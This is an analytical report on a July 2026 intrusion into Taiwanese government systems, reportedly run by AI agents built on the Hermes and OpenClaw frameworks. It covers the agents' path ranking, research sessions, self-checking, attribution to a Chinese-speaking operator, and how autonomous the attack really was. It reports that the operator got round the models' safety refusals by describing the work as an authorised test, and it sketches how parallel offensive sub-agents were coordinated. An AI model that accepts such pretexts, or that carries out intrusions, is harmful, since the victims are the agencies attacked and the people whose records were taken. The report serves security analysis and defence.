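The sub-agents were labeled A to Q, and up to eight ran at once, each with its own target or technique. Exploring ChatGPT compares the arrangement to an office where Agent E checks whether Agent C really found anything, while Agent F looks for new techniques after a first approach fails. Lagonsin reports that Dream compared the operation to a coordinated offensive team.

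There are at most 17 labels, but 12 waves of eight sub-agents would have needed 96, one for each sub-agent. Either most waves were much smaller than eight, or the tool reused labels in later waves. If it reused them, a label might have stood for a lasting role, such as checker, with each new sub-agent taking over its predecessor's notes. That would make the sub-agents more like a human team than a series of one-off helpers.

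The sub-agents reported what they had tried and the results, and the tool used those reports to plan the next wave. For example, if a sub-agent reported that a test page no longer existed, the next wave could leave it out. But a mistake in a report can also affect every plan based on it.

The Hermes and OpenClaw frameworks supplied only part of the tool. Tenable writes that the operator added the software that chose the targets and techniques and coordinated the sub-agents. In the post that CyberScoop quotes, Dream cites "Bayesian prioritization, self-correction loops, and adaptive research cycles" as signs of the tool's sophistication. Amir Becker's statement that every component is publicly available therefore fits the two frameworks better than it fits the software the operator added. The operator may have built that software from public code too, but would still have had to adapt it to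 the attack.

### Ranking the attack paths

The term "Bayesian" comes from Thomas Bayes, an eighteenth-century English clergyman who worked on probability. A Bayesian method starts with an estimate and revises it as evidence arrives. A program can do this with numbers, and a mechanic does it informally when a car won't start. The mechanic suspects the battery first, but begins to suspect something else if the headlights come on brightly.

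According to SecureWorld, the tool scored individual findings by the strength of the evidence for them, and scored whole attack paths separately. Both scores are necessary because a path usually depends on several findings, so one that starts from a certain finding can still fail at its last step. Dream counted 14 attack paths. As the scores changed, the tool shifted its effort to the paths that looked most likely to work, rather than trying everything.

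SecureWorld and Lagonsin describe the scores as measuring the chance of getting in, and neither article mentions a score for the value of what the intruders would find. A tool that ranks only by likelihood will rank an easy route to a list of meeting-room bookings above a difficult route to prosecutors' files. A person could correct for that by choosing the targets. Trey Ford of Bugcrowd also doubts that an agent would notice "the one weird misconfiguration" that an experienced researcher spots at once, and a weakness that no agent notices can't be ranked.

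It is hard to tell how much the ranking contributed to the result. A poor ranking matters much less to a tool whose eight sub-agents can follow several paths at once than to two people who could lose a week on the wrong one. Ford told SecureWorld that an agent "never stops working and never runs out of ideas when one path fails". That persistence could explain much of the success in July even if the ranking was mediocre. A proper test would compare the tool's results with and without the scores against the same systems, but Dream's archive records only one operation.

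### The 99% forecast

SecureWorld reports one of the tool's predictions, a 99% chance of success for using the cracked accounts to enter the internal systems behind the shared login. This then worked for 84 of the 85 accounts, or 98.8%, which SecureWorld treats as confirming the prediction.

The two percentages are similar, but the forecast was about whether the path would work, while the result is the share of accounts for which it worked. If only 40 accounts had got through, the intruders would still have been inside the internal systems, and the forecast would have been just as correct.

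One correct forecast is also very little evidence of a forecaster's accuracy. To test a weather service, a statistician collects all the days it gave a 90% chance of rain and counts how many were wet. A tool that gave 99% to all 14 of its paths would look as good on this single path as a tool that estimated the odds very well. If the paths it rated at 99% really worked only 70% of the time, the tool would be seriously overconfident, but this path would still have had a 70% chance of working.

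The 84 successes are weak evidence against this objection, because all the accounts passed through the same connection, which didn't require a second proof of identity. Once one stolen account had worked there, nearly all the others were likely to work too.

Because the 85 accounts shared one connection, they count for little more than a single test. If they had been separate tests, each with a 70% chance of success, the probability of 84 or more successes would have been less than one in a hundred billion, which would have ruled out the overconfident tool in the example.

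This forecast is weaker still because it comes from the path that SecureWorld describes as the tool's most successful. Anyone who picks the best of 14 paths afterwards is likely to pick one with a flattering forecast. A path's score also rose as the tool confirmed its steps, so a score of 99% may partly reflect that the tool had already tested most of the path. SecureWorld places the forecast before the run, but doesn't report whether a first account had already got through by then.

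The outcome was easy to predict in any case, since any experienced intruder with a working password and no second check to pass would have expected to get in. The forecasts for the other 13 paths would be more informative, especially any near 50%, where good judgement makes the most difference. The archive presumably contains these forecasts, and Dream could publish each score beside its outcome without naming any weaknesses.

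### Learning Cycles

When a route was blocked, the tool could start a session labeled "Learning Cycle" in its logs. It searched published security research, databases of known vulnerabilities and the code-sharing website GitHub for techniques suited to the software the target government used. It then applied what it found in the next wave.

Vulnerability databases are public so that system owners can find out what to repair, and researchers publish their work so that others can check it and build defences. Human intruders read the same pages, but the tool could search them at any hour and immediately compare what it found with its notes on the target.

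There is better evidence that the tool ran these Learning Cycles than that they helped. CyberScoop, SecureWorld, Lagonsin and Tenable all describe the searches, but none connects a particular search to a particular break-in. The intruders got in through basic weaknesses, such as guessable passwords and forgotten test functions, which a capable language model would know about from its training without looking them up. Learning Cycles would help more against unusual or recently updated software, which the model's training might not cover.

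An unsuccessful search can still be useful, since it may lead the tool to abandon a path and reassign its sub-agents. The archive might show how often that happened. The press accounts don't give the number of Learning Cycles or the share that led to a new attempt.

### Checking its own findings

Language models often state wrong things with confidence, which is a particular problem when sub-agents rely on each other's reports. To address this, the Taiwan tool had separate agents recheck a finding before treating it as confirmed. SecureWorld reports six rounds of independent verification in the tool's logs. Dream regards the rechecking as a sign that the tool was carrying out and validating an intrusion campaign, rather than only producing suggestions as a simpler system would.

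The tool discarded its seven false positives in this way, including the supposed database flaw that was really a mail-server timeout. That mistake is understandable because a slow reply can be a sign of a flaw, though it is far more often a sign of a busy machine. An intruder who believed the first reading might have spent hours on a flaw that didn't exist.

The number of discarded findings, seven, is hard to interpret without knowing how many the tool checked. If it checked ten, most of its initial findings were wrong and the checks were badly needed. Seven out of several hundred could mean that the initial findings were mostly right, or that the checks were lax and missed many errors. The figure also counts only the mistakes the tool caught. Strict checks can also discard real weaknesses, and an intruder would rarely discover that this had happened.

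"Independent" may be too strong as well, since agents of the same tool can share a mistake. The strength of the check depends on what a round consisted of. Rereading another agent's notes is a weaker check than sending the server a new request, because the server's response doesn't depend on the model's predictions. Dream says the tool achieved real compromises, which suggests that at least some rounds included new requests, since trying an account on a system shows whether it gives access.

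### Adapting a plan and improving a model

Nothing that Dream has disclosed shows that the AI itself became more capable over the four days, though names such as "Learning Cycle" and "self-correction" can suggest it. A language model's abilities depend on billions of internal numbers, which its developer sets during training and which normally stay the same during use. When the tool read an article about a technique, the text went into the model's input and perhaps into the tool's notes. If someone had deleted the notes on the third day, the same model would have had to start over.

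A self-improving model would have to improve its own internal numbers or build a more capable successor. That would be much more serious, because the gain would carry over to other tasks and could make the next improvement easier. ClawBeat's *How AI is reshaping the economics of cyberattacks and defense* (2026), an AI-generated summary of an opinion article by Kfir Fleischer, makes the same distinction, calling the tool a self-adapting attacker and not a self-improving model.

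Dream's post lists "fine-tuning of decision logic" as part of the work needed to build such a system. This probably means that people adjusted how the tool made its choices, since the phrase refers to decision logic and the passage is about building the system. Readers who know AI could misread the phrase, because "fine-tuning" in that field usually means giving a finished model extra training.

ThreatCluster notes that Hermes generates its own skill files instead of relying on ones that users contribute. A tool that collects such files can get better at a job without any change to its model.

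| What changes | Where the change is stored | Evidence in the July case |
|---|---|---|
| The plan | Scores and assignments for the next wave | Dream describes both |
| The tool's know-how | Notes and reusable instruction files | Learning Cycle results went into later waves; the press accounts mention no reusable files |
| The model | Its internal numbers | None disclosed |

The second row means that an operator could copy the notes and files into a new operation, and the tool would begin it better prepared than it began this one. How much that helped would depend on how similar the next target was and how well the model could follow the instructions.

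### The unidentified model

Dream reportedly could not determine which language model the attackers used. The 160-megabyte archive was far too small to hold a capable model, which takes up many gigabytes. It held a lot of model-written text, but such text is seldom reliable evidence of which model wrote it. A framework's settings normally include the name of the model it connects to, so the missing name is a little surprising. The operator may have kept the settings in another folder or removed them. A relay service that passes requests to many companies' models could also have hidden the name.

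Several reports are more definite than this allows. CyberScoop writes that the hackers used "open-source artificial intelligence models", while Lagonsin reports Dream as saying that the tool was built from "public AI models", which is a different claim. A public model may be one that a company keeps on its own servers and anyone can pay to use over the internet. An open model, or more exactly an open-weight model, is one whose internal numbers anyone can download to run the model on their own machines.

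Dream's post may have encouraged the confusion. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1646* reproduces the post's opening lines, which describe the rising ability of open-weight models in general and don't identify the model used in this case. The database's entry names Hermes and OpenClaw but lists the model only as "Large language models".

The use of open frameworks doesn't prove that the model was open, because an open framework can send its requests to a closed model. The hacker in the separate Unit 42 case ran Hermes with a DeepSeek model but used models from both Chinese and Western companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits*. Silent Lynx also ran Hermes mainly with DeepSeek's models. These two cases make DeepSeek a reasonable guess for Taiwan, but only a guess, since its models are popular with all kinds of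 users. SecureWorld reports that the operator overcame the models' safety refusals by misdescribing the work. The refusals don't help identify the models, because both open and closed models decline some harmful requests.

Hogue-Spears tells security leaders to ask which model ran the operation whenever an attack like this is disclosed. The answer would help separate the model's contribution from that of the software around it. Tenable found "strikingly similar capability levels" in the Taiwan operation, the Unit 42 case and JADEPUFFER, and attributes this to freely available tools, including DeepSeek. That may be right, but because the Taiwan model is unknown, the comparison can't show how much the frameworks contributed by themselves. A weaker model might have failed even with the same scores and research sessions.

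The answer would also show whether anyone could have intervened. If the operator ran an open-weight model on private machines, no company could have noticed the activity or closed an account. If the requests went to a company's servers, that company may still have logs of them. Those logs would be a second record of the four days, independent of the attackers' own, and might show when a person typed an instruction.

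## What Taiwan confirmed on 13 August, and who was behind the attack

Dream's post on 12 August did not name the country that was attacked. The Financial Times identified it as Taiwan that day, citing one anonymous person familiar with the matter. The newspaper's opening line, which OODA Loop's *China-linked hackers hit Taiwan in unprecedented ‘autonomous’ AI cyber attack* reproduces, also blamed "suspected Chinese hackers". Less than a day later, on 13 August, Taiwan's digital ministry, MODA, confirmed that Taiwan was the victim but left open who was behind the attack.

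### The ministry's statement

The confirmation came in a news release from MODA's Administration for Cyber Security. According to the Reuters story in AsiaOne, MODA's monitoring units detected an "abnormal attack" on government agencies in July. The National Institute of Cyber Security began issuing warnings on 20 July while it investigated. The investigation found clear signs of an "overseas source" and a mixture of manual operations and AI agents such as OpenClaw, which MODA called a hybrid approach.

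MODA added that it had fully investigated the sources, methods and scope of the attacks, and that the affected agencies had finished handling them. "Handling" could mean anything from resetting some passwords to rebuilding a server. Press accounts of the statement don't mention whether anyone had told the officials whose records the intruders took.

News reports differ on one part of the ministry's statement. Focus Taiwan's *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites* (2026), a story from Taiwan's Central News Agency, says that AI agents in general can use backup and test systems as stepping stones. CNN and SecureWorld apply a similar remark to the July agents. If Focus Taiwan is right, the ministry was describing a general threat, and not necessarily how these intruders moved between systems. The apparent match with the forgotten test functions in Dream's account would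 then be much weaker.

### Comparing the two accounts

In the passages that Reuters, CNN and Focus Taiwan quote, MODA does not mention Dream or repeat its figures. MODA and Dream are still almost certainly describing the same operation, because MODA issued its statement after the Financial Times story, and the month, type of target and software all match.

| Point | Dream | MODA |
|---|---|---|
| Victim | An unnamed government in Asia | Taiwanese government agencies |
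| Timing | Four days in early July | Detected in July, with no start date |
| Software | Hermes and OpenClaw | OpenClaw in the statement, both in a later bulletin |
| Role of people | Largely autonomous agents | Manual operations combined with agents |
| Accounts | 85 cracked | No figure |
| Personnel records | More than 2,500 taken | No figure |
| Nuclear safety agency and energy companies | Scanned | No mention |
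| Origin | A Chinese-language operator | Overseas, with no country named |

MODA has not confirmed any of Dream's counts. It hasn't disputed them either, which is slight evidence that they are accurate, since a government has a reason to correct exaggerated figures. If MODA did establish the full scope of the attack, it must have its own totals.

*「前所未有」AI自主網攻！台灣85政府帳號、核安機關遭駭*, from the Taiwanese broadcaster SETN, describes 85 government accounts and the nuclear safety agency as hacked in its headline, then mentions MODA's confirmation in its summary. A reader could wrongly conclude that the ministry had confirmed a break-in at the nuclear agency. SETN also gives a total of 81 agents over the four days, or just under seven per attack wave, but MODA has not confirmed that total.

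Reuters, CNN and Focus Taiwan don't quote the justice ministry, which could say how many people the stolen records cover, or the nuclear safety agency, which could say whether anyone got into its systems.

### The July bulletin

In *資通安全網路月報* (2026), its monthly cybersecurity bulletin for July, the Ministry of Digital Affairs (MODA) reports that hackers used open-source agents, including OpenClaw and Hermes Agent, against government websites. In one case they broke into a cloud service, which led to a data leak, and in others they exploited existing weaknesses in individual websites. The mention of Hermes brings MODA's account closer to Dream's, and the use of existing weaknesses fits Dream's report that the attackers used no zero-day.

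The details match less well. The website flaws in the bulletin let outsiders reach a site's database or files, while most of the break-ins Dream described involved guessable passwords and missing login checks. The cloud service might be one of the data services Dream described under another name, or its breach might be a separate incident. The bulletin covers the whole month, and the Chinese word for "hackers" could mean one operator or several.

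The bulletin may not be independent of Dream either. It mentions an event from 31 July, so MODA could have finished it after Dream's post appeared and taken the name Hermes from the post.

Only one sentence of the 15-page bulletin is about the agents, and the bulletin opens with a long article on quantum computers and encryption. MODA counted 145 incident reports for July, 62 of them from exercises, and the total was 38% lower than in July 2025. The low total doesn't mean that July was safe, because the theft of thousands of personnel records counts the same as a minor break-in.

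### Sixteen days between the last wave and the first alerts

Tenable dates the 12 attack waves to 1–4 July. The table sets the later events against the last of them.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days after the last recorded wave |
|---|---|---|
| 1–4 July | The 12 attack waves | 0 |
| 9 July | Taiwan's national cybersecurity council discusses threats from frontier AI models | 5 |
| 20 July | First alerts to agencies | 16 |
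| 12 August | Dream publishes its post and the Financial Times names Taiwan | 39 |
| 13 August | MODA confirms the attack | 40 |

HSToday's *Taiwan Government Says It Was Hit by ‘Abnormal’ AI-Assisted Cyberattack* wrongly reports that the attack began on 20 July. In the Reuters version of the statement, that is the day the warnings began. The mistake makes Taiwan's response look much faster than it was, because it implies that the warnings started on the first day of the attack.

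What happened during the 16 days is less clear. Taiwan's Cyber Security Management Act requires government agencies and certain designated organisations to report an incident within one hour, according to *數發部：AI助駭客網攻 十多家企業共800萬筆個資外洩* (謝, 2026). The hour presumably starts when an agency notices something. Either the agencies noticed nothing for most of the 16 days, or somebody noticed early and the government took days to work out what to tell the others. MODA's phrase "in July" is consistent with both. The gap could also be shorter than it looks, because 4 July is when the recorded waves end, and the intruders may have continued outside the archive.

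The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第27次主管會議紀錄* (2026), the minutes of a senior staff meeting on 18 August, mentions the meeting on 9 July but doesn't connect it with the intrusion. The July meeting isn't clear evidence that officials already knew about the intrusion, because the subject could have come up anyway. The ministry's own agency had warned in May about attacks with new AI models, and the council also discussed setting up a team to protect Taiwan's offices abroad.

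### What the government did next

MODA said on 13 August that the government had drawn up protective guidelines and strengthened monitoring across agencies to block such attacks early. Several other measures that could help were under way before the attack. According to the minutes, the Administration for Cyber Security started joint audits of 15 large IT contractors on 21 May on behalf of 121 agencies, and auditors visited four of the contractors in July. The administration also invited friendly hackers to look for flaws in software that agencies rely on and encouraged them to use AI tools.

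On 31 July, after the first alerts, the administration published a guide to handling incidents, with checklists for stolen accounts, ransomware and other common cases. The guide is for companies' non-technical staff, so it is unlikely to be a response to a break-in at a ministry.

The minutes don't mention the July attack, although MODA had confirmed it five days earlier. That means little, because the public version leaves out the discussion items and the minister's instructions.

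Kenny Huang, who chairs the Taiwan Network Information Center, told CNN that every country, not only Taiwan, still had significant gaps in law, technical capability and policy. The following months somewhat supported this view. On 12 November the deputy head of the Administration for Cyber Security said that AI-assisted hackers had recently hit more than ten companies, and that about 8 million personal records had leaked. 謝 also reports that two more public bodies had reported incidents by then: an engineering office of the Taipei city government in late September and the Bureau of Consular Affairs in early November. The bureau lost some personal data. Nothing in the briefing connects these cases with the July operator, and the official didn't specifically say that AI was involved in the two government incidents.

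The deputy head advised companies that suffer a leak to fix the weakness quickly, notify their users and collect less personal data. This advice would also apply to the agencies that lost records in July.

### What the Chinese text can establish

The main public clue to the attackers is that the operation's internal communications were in Simplified Chinese, the writing system used in mainland China and Singapore. Taiwan and Hong Kong use Traditional characters. The great majority of people who write Simplified Chinese live on the mainland, so the clue points there. OODA Loop's *China-Linked Hacker Shows AI Capabilities in APAC Attack* calls the communications strong evidence that the attackers "spoke simplified Chinese", though the term refers to writing, not speech.

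Any Traditional Chinese in the archive would be much weaker evidence of where the operator came from. Taiwanese government websites use it, so agents that copied text from those sites or took notes on them would have collected Traditional characters regardless.

AI agents also make language weaker evidence of who was behind an attack. The agents wrote much of the text in the archive, and a language model usually answers in the language of its instructions, so notes in Simplified Chinese suggest instructions in Simplified Chinese. But an operator who wanted to look Chinese could get the same result by adding one sentence to the instructions. Before AI agents, a forger had to write hundreds of notes in convincing Chinese or hire someone who could.

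The best explanation is still that the operator reads Chinese. A false trail seems unlikely, because someone faking it would have had to run a four-day operation from notes in a foreign language. And if the archive became public by accident, the operator didn't mean for anyone else to read it.

A Chinese-speaking hacker may work for an intelligence service, a private company that sells to one, a criminal group or nobody, so speaking Chinese does not establish a link to the Chinese state. The experts CNN consulted thought a link to China highly probable, but they left open whether the instigator was "public or private". Taipei Times and Focus Taiwan both write that the operators were likely "connected to China", which could describe either a government ministry or a private individual.

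The choice of targets makes state involvement more likely. Justice ministry personnel records and a nuclear safety agency would interest a foreign intelligence service more than most criminals, and no ransom demand is known. China also has the most obvious motive to spy on Taiwan. That motive is a reasonable ground for suspicion, but it would apply to almost any espionage case in Taiwan, so it can't show who ran this attack.

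Investigators usually identify a group by things it has used before, such as rented servers or its own malicious programs, or by habits in the way it works. The July operator built on two frameworks that anyone can download, which removes some of these traces. The use of Chinese isn't enough to identify the operator either. The hacker in Unit 42's separate case also used Chinese and Hermes, and nobody has publicly connected the two. Dream has named culprits before, as when it traced the phishing campaign around the Gaza talks to Homeland Justice. It named none here, probably because it found no good match.

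### Taipei and Beijing

Taiwan's silence about China is more surprising than Dream's, because MODA said it had fully investigated the source, and Taiwan's National Security Bureau had openly blamed China in January for millions of attempted intrusions a day. MODA may have evidence that it doesn't want to reveal, or its evidence may fall short of proof. "Overseas" could mean only that the connections came from foreign servers, which a hacker anywhere can rent.

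Some news reports went further than Dream or MODA. TechRadar states as fact that "China launched" the attack. Paganini uses "China-linked hackers" in the headline but adds "reportedly" in the first sentence. SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems* more accurately reports that many people suspected China but Taiwan did not confirm which country was responsible.

China's Taiwan Affairs Office did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the attack. CNN contacted the same office, China's foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration, but its story included no reply from any of them. A denial would have been weak evidence of China's innocence, because a government would probably deny the attack whether or not it was responsible.

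## How much of the attack ran without people

Accounts differ on how much of the July attack was automated. Dream's researchers described it as the first observed "end-to-end autonomous" attack on a government, according to Tom's Hardware, but Dream called it "near-autonomous" in a post quoted by CyberScoop. Kenny Huang of the Taiwan Network Information Center told CNN that it was believed to be the first disclosed case of a "fully automated" attack on a government. MODA, Taiwan's digital ministry, said that hackers had combined manual operations with AI agents.

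The stronger claims continued after MODA's statement. On 21 August, eight days later, the Taipei Times still described a "fully AI autonomous attack". SecureWorld uses "Fully Autonomous" in its headline and "minimal human steering" in its opening paragraphs.

### What "autonomous" means here

An AI-run cyberattack can be compared to a driverless taxi trip. People call the trip driverless because nobody steers, even though a passenger picks the destination and engineers built the car. If someone in a control room takes over at a blocked junction, the trip is slightly less driverless than it appeared.

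An "autonomous" attack can mean that nobody directed it step by step, or that nobody intervened at all between the first wave and the last. Lagonsin reports the weaker claim, that the agents worked "without human direction at each step". That would still be true if the operator had read the results after every wave and changed the plan. CNN's report makes the stronger claim, that the system carried out intrusions and decided what to do next without human intervention.

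Dream's post also uses the phrase "without human intervention", but CyberScoop presents this as something the attackers had set up the tool to be able to do, so people may still have directed part of the attack.

### The case for high autonomy

According to the archive, the tool did most of the work that normally requires a person during an intrusion. It chose the next route, looked for alternatives when one failed, and discarded false positives, running up to eight sub-agents at once over four days. One person could hardly have directed every step of eight parallel lines of work, and a team large enough to do so would have had little reason to build the tool.

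Tenable also contrasts the July attack with earlier ones, in which a person ran the operation and AI sped up one task, such as writing phishing emails or sorting scan results. It writes that in July the agents chose which systems to map and which techniques to look up. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, told SC Media that attackers had used AI for parts of their work for some time. He said the real change was that agents coordinated several stages and kept working towards the goal with much less human help.

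Collin Hogue-Spears of Black Duck, who criticised Dream's post on several other points, agreed in comments to TechRadar that the agents "ran the intrusion end to end", though with familiar techniques. His agreement is stronger evidence than praise from uncritical commentators, but he too was relying on Dream's description of the files.

Counting steps is a poor way to measure how much of the attack ran without people, because a few human decisions could have mattered more than all the automated ones. Suppose each of the 81 agents reported by the broadcaster SETN took 50 steps, or about 4,000 in all, and a person approved the plan for each of the 12 waves. People would then have made only about 0.3% of the decisions, and the attack would look almost entirely autonomous by that count.

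### The objections

Cris Thomas, a researcher at the code security company Semgrep, told Reuters that there was "still a human in there somewhere". Somebody had to choose whom to attack, set an objective and instruct the tool. He thought "a capable operator" was in charge.

Kevin Surace, chief executive of the security company TokenCore, told SC Media that people selected the targets, defined the objectives, assembled the framework and reportedly persuaded the model that it was taking part in an authorised security test. He preferred to call the attack "near-autonomous", and Tenable later adopted the term, citing him. Diana Kelley of Noma Security told SecureWorld that people "appear to have selected the initial targets and objectives" and that agents could do much of the rest.

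These experts spoke within about a day of Dream's post, and the reports don't suggest that any of them had seen the archive. They inferred what people did from how agent frameworks work. The inference is strong because an agent does nothing until someone gives it a task, and Hermes and OpenClaw have no built-in attack plan.

But everything on Surace's list could have happened before 1 July. Surace, Cris Thomas and Kelley never say that a person took part after the attack began, so their objections don't contradict Dream's account of the four days. A reader commenting on Slashdot's *China-Linked Hackers Used AI To Run First-Ever 'Autonomous' Cyberattack On Taiwan* replied to this kind of objection by asking whether employees stop being intelligent because a manager tells them what to do.

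Choosing the target is less important than it sounds, because hackers employed by an intelligence agency don't usually choose their own. If a superior picks the ministry and agents do everything else, a person is still in charge, but the agents have taken over the hackers' job. Assembling the tool and getting round the model's refusals differ from choosing the target because they are technical tasks that a superior would probably have to give to a specialist.

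The reports disagree about who got round the refusals. Tenable writes in one place that the agents bypassed their own safety limits, which would be remarkable if they did it unprompted. But it later quotes Surace, who says people did this, as do SecureWorld and CyberScoop. Tenable's first version is probably loose wording.

### Dream's remark on tuning

The best evidence of skilled human work is Dream's statement in its post that such a system needs careful adjustment to its task. CyberScoop reads this as Dream acknowledging that people had to tinker with the system.

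The choices people make in building a tool still affect what it does when it runs on its own. If a programmer writes a rule that a separate agent must recheck every finding, the agents will recheck findings for four days with nobody watching. A person presumably also wrote the rules the tool used to rank its attack paths.

It is unclear from the remark when the operator tuned the tool. If the operator finished in June, perhaps after trials on other systems, the tool could still have run alone in July. If the operator was adjusting it between waves, then a person was intervening in the attack and may have been partly responsible for the improvement from one wave to the next. Dream describes what "building" such a system takes, which suggests the earlier date, though programmers often keep building a tool while they use it.

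### The decisions one by one

The table separates the decisions that people probably made from those the archive credits to the tool.

| Decision | Made by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| First target | People | Inference, since an agent needs a task to start |
| Aim | People | The same inference |
| Building the tool | People | Dream's remark on tuning; Surace |
| Choice of path | The tool | Scores and assignments in the archive |
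| Response to failure | The tool | Changes of tactics and research sessions in the archive |
| Widening to new organisations | Not disclosed | Reports disagree |
| Stopping | Not disclosed | Reports give no reason |

The agents may have had less freedom to choose their path than the table suggests. According to CPO Magazine's *Autonomous AI Cyber Attack on Taiwan Linked to Suspected Chinese Hackers*, they had orders to keep evaluating targets and to put the most valuable ones first. Other accounts mention only the likelihood of success as a criterion. If CPO Magazine is right, somebody probably had to tell the tool what made a target valuable, and the tool then applied that standard without further human input.

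Reports disagree most about whether people or the AI expanded the attack to government suppliers, a nuclear safety agency and energy companies. Tom's Hardware and Focus Taiwan, which both rely on the Financial Times, write that "the attackers" expanded their activity, which suggests people. SecureWorld says the system moved on, and Tenable says the agents chose when to expand into new sectors. CyberScoop quotes Dream as attributing the expansion to "the attacker". That could mean the operator or the tool, because Amir Becker of Dream told CNN that the tool was "an attacker that strategizes, learns, and adjusts on its own".

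This is the most important gap in the table, because selecting a nuclear safety agency is a decision about whom to attack. An agent could have found the suppliers by following links from the first systems. Energy companies are a less obvious next step from a government portal, so a person may have added them, or the original instructions may have been broad enough to include them.

How much the agents decided on their own also affects the judgement of who was behind the attack. Tenable treats the sequence of targets as matching China's known intelligence priorities, but also says the agents decided to expand the attack. Both can be true if the agents were following a list or a broad order from the operator. But if they picked the nuclear agency only because it looked easy to reach, the choice is weak evidence of what the operator wanted.

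The attack may have ended because the operator had set a time limit, ran out of money for the model, or decided that the tool had collected enough. The recorded waves may also have ended only because later files went somewhere else. The government's first alerts came 16 days after the last recorded wave, so they can't have been the cause. If the operator decided during the attack when to stop it, they must have been following the results at least towards the end, and could presumably have stepped in earlier.

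### Whether anyone stepped in during the four days

Much of the dispute is therefore about wording. Dream, Surace and Kelley could agree on the first five rows of the table and still describe the attack differently, depending on whether they count the preparation as part of it. Huang's "fully automated" also fits those rows if he meant only the intrusion.

MODA's statement may contradict the claim that nobody intervened, depending partly on the translation. In the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, MODA describes hackers combining "manual operations" with attacks assisted by AI agents. CNN's report uses "conventional operations", and Focus Taiwan's uses "conventional hacking". Manual work during the intrusion would contradict the claim because it needs a person at a keyboard, but "conventional" could also describe an ordinary scanning program of the kind that has run for years without AI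 or much human attention.

Even the Reuters version leaves room for doubt. MODA investigated from the victims' side, where servers record requests but not whether a person or an agent sent them. Very fast or evenly spaced requests suggest a program. Slow, irregular ones suggest a person, but they can also come from an agent that pauses to wait for its model. MODA may also have been describing several intrusions in July, some of them manual. MODA could clear up much of this by naming one step that a person carried out and its date.

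The attack averaged three waves a day, so an operator could easily have reviewed the results and made changes between waves. CPO Magazine reports that the tool carried what it learned in each wave into the next without human intervention, but does not say how Dream established that nobody helped make the plans.

The Simplified Chinese text in the archive may help show how much of the attack ran without people. SecureWorld describes it as internal status reports, which agents could have written for each other or for a person. Tenable calls it "internal operator communications", which sounds more like messages from people. If Tenable is right, Dream already has some of the messages that would show what the operator did.

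### Fewer people, or less skilled ones

Becker's argument that an operation like this no longer needs a large team depends on how much of the attack ran without people. Morey Haber of BeyondTrust made a stronger claim that also depends on this, telling SecureWorld that an attacker "no longer needs highly skilled operators" because AI can do the work. Chris Lentricchia of Sweet Security similarly told SC Media that AI collapses the skill gap.

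The July case is better evidence that AI lets fewer people run an attack than that it lets less skilled people run one. If the agents worked alone for most of the four days, one person could have done what used to take several. Harry Thomas says a single operator could potentially direct the equivalent of a whole offensive team, and he describes AI as "multiplying" hackers, not replacing them. But Dream's remark on tuning and Cris Thomas's phrase "capable operator" both suggest that this person had to be skilled.

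The Next Web's *Taiwan says AI agents helped hack its government in four days* calls the AI "an accelerant rather than a replacement", then says that such tools give almost anyone the resources of a state. These are different claims, because an accelerant mainly helps people who already know what they are doing. To help almost anyone, the tools would have to replace a good deal of expertise.

Tenable cites the separate Hermes user whom Unit 42 exposed as evidence that the barrier is collapsing, since that person built comparable tools alone. The case shows that one person can be enough, but it is much weaker evidence that an unskilled person can do it. Unit 42 found that this hacker's AI agent searched for targets and started attacks by itself, but that the confirmed damage came from manual work, which by Tenable's own account included stealing data from three targets. The hacker therefore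 still had the skills that the agent was supposed to make unnecessary.

The Taiwan tool seems to have gone further, because Dream says the agents carried out the actual break-ins. Haber expects criminals eventually to sell such tools, as they already sell ransomware. A buyer wouldn't need the builder's skill if the tool could finish a job alone. But if the July operator had to step in every few hours, a buyer without that skill would soon get stuck. This forecast therefore depends more on how much people helped during those four days than on whether a person chose the target.

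Matt Hartman of the security company Merlin Group told SC Media that the important detail "isn't the autonomy" but the economics. The two are hard to separate, though, because skilled labour is a large part of the cost of an intrusion, and autonomy would reduce that cost. An attack that needs one expert's attention all day is cheaper than one that needs ten experts, but much more expensive than one that needs an expert only at the start.

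### What would settle it

The operator's timestamped instructions would be the most useful evidence. If the operator gave one long instruction on 1 July and nothing more, the description "end-to-end autonomous" would be largely justified, whereas dozens of corrections over the four days would support MODA's "hybrid approach". Dream could publish the number of human messages per day without their text, which would avoid helping another attacker.

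If each wave began as soon as the last one finished, even at four in the morning, the tool was probably starting them itself. Long gaps at night would suggest that a person had to start each wave, although an operator might also have scheduled the attack for office hours to blend in with normal traffic. Changes to the tool's code between 1 and 4 July would also be a sign of human work, provided archiving preserved the files' original dates and the agents couldn't edit the code themselves.

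The Unit 42 case suggests that such records can be good enough to separate the two kinds of work. The hacker in that case directed the agent through the messaging service Telegram, and according to Tenable, the exposed workspace included session logs from the autonomous runs. Dream says it has the complete workspace from the July operation, so it may be able to do the same.

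## Whether it was the first attack of its kind: cases from 2025 to November 2026

Most reports call the July attack a first, but they differ on what it was the first of. TechRadar's headline makes the broadest claim, "World-first", which would cover attacks on any kind of target, including those nobody has made public. The Tom's Hardware headline says "first-ever", but the article limits the claim to attacks that researchers have observed on governments. The table shows what would disprove each version.

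| Claim | Where it appears | What would disprove it |
|---|---|---|
| World's first autonomous attack | TechRadar | Any earlier autonomous attack, even a secret one |
| First publicly known autonomous attack on a government | CyberScoop; CNN's report in Egypt Independent | An earlier published case |
| One of the first documented breaches of a government by autonomous agents | Lagonsin | A long list of earlier published cases |
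| More autonomy against a government than Amir Becker of Dream had ever seen | Paganini | Only something in Becker's own experience |

SC Media calls the attack one of the first known times "a nation-state attacked a government" with mainstream AI tools. SC Media hedges on whether the attack was the first, but assumes that a state was responsible, which neither Dream nor Taiwan had said.

Dream later used stronger language. In August it had written "near-autonomous" and blamed no state. *Chained PHP2Shell Exploit Roots 25 Servers, including US Government Servers* (2026), Dream's 26 October post about a different attack, links to the August post with the words "fully autonomous nation-state attack", though the wording of a link is not a formal accusation.

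### The Claude campaign of 2025

The strongest earlier candidate for the first attack of this kind is the espionage campaign that Anthropic described in November 2025. In mid-September that year, the company noticed a group, which it judged to be sponsored by the Chinese state, using its programming agent Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of break-ins, but says the agents gained access to both technology companies and government agencies. The Taiwan attack was therefore not the first in which AI agents broke into a government.

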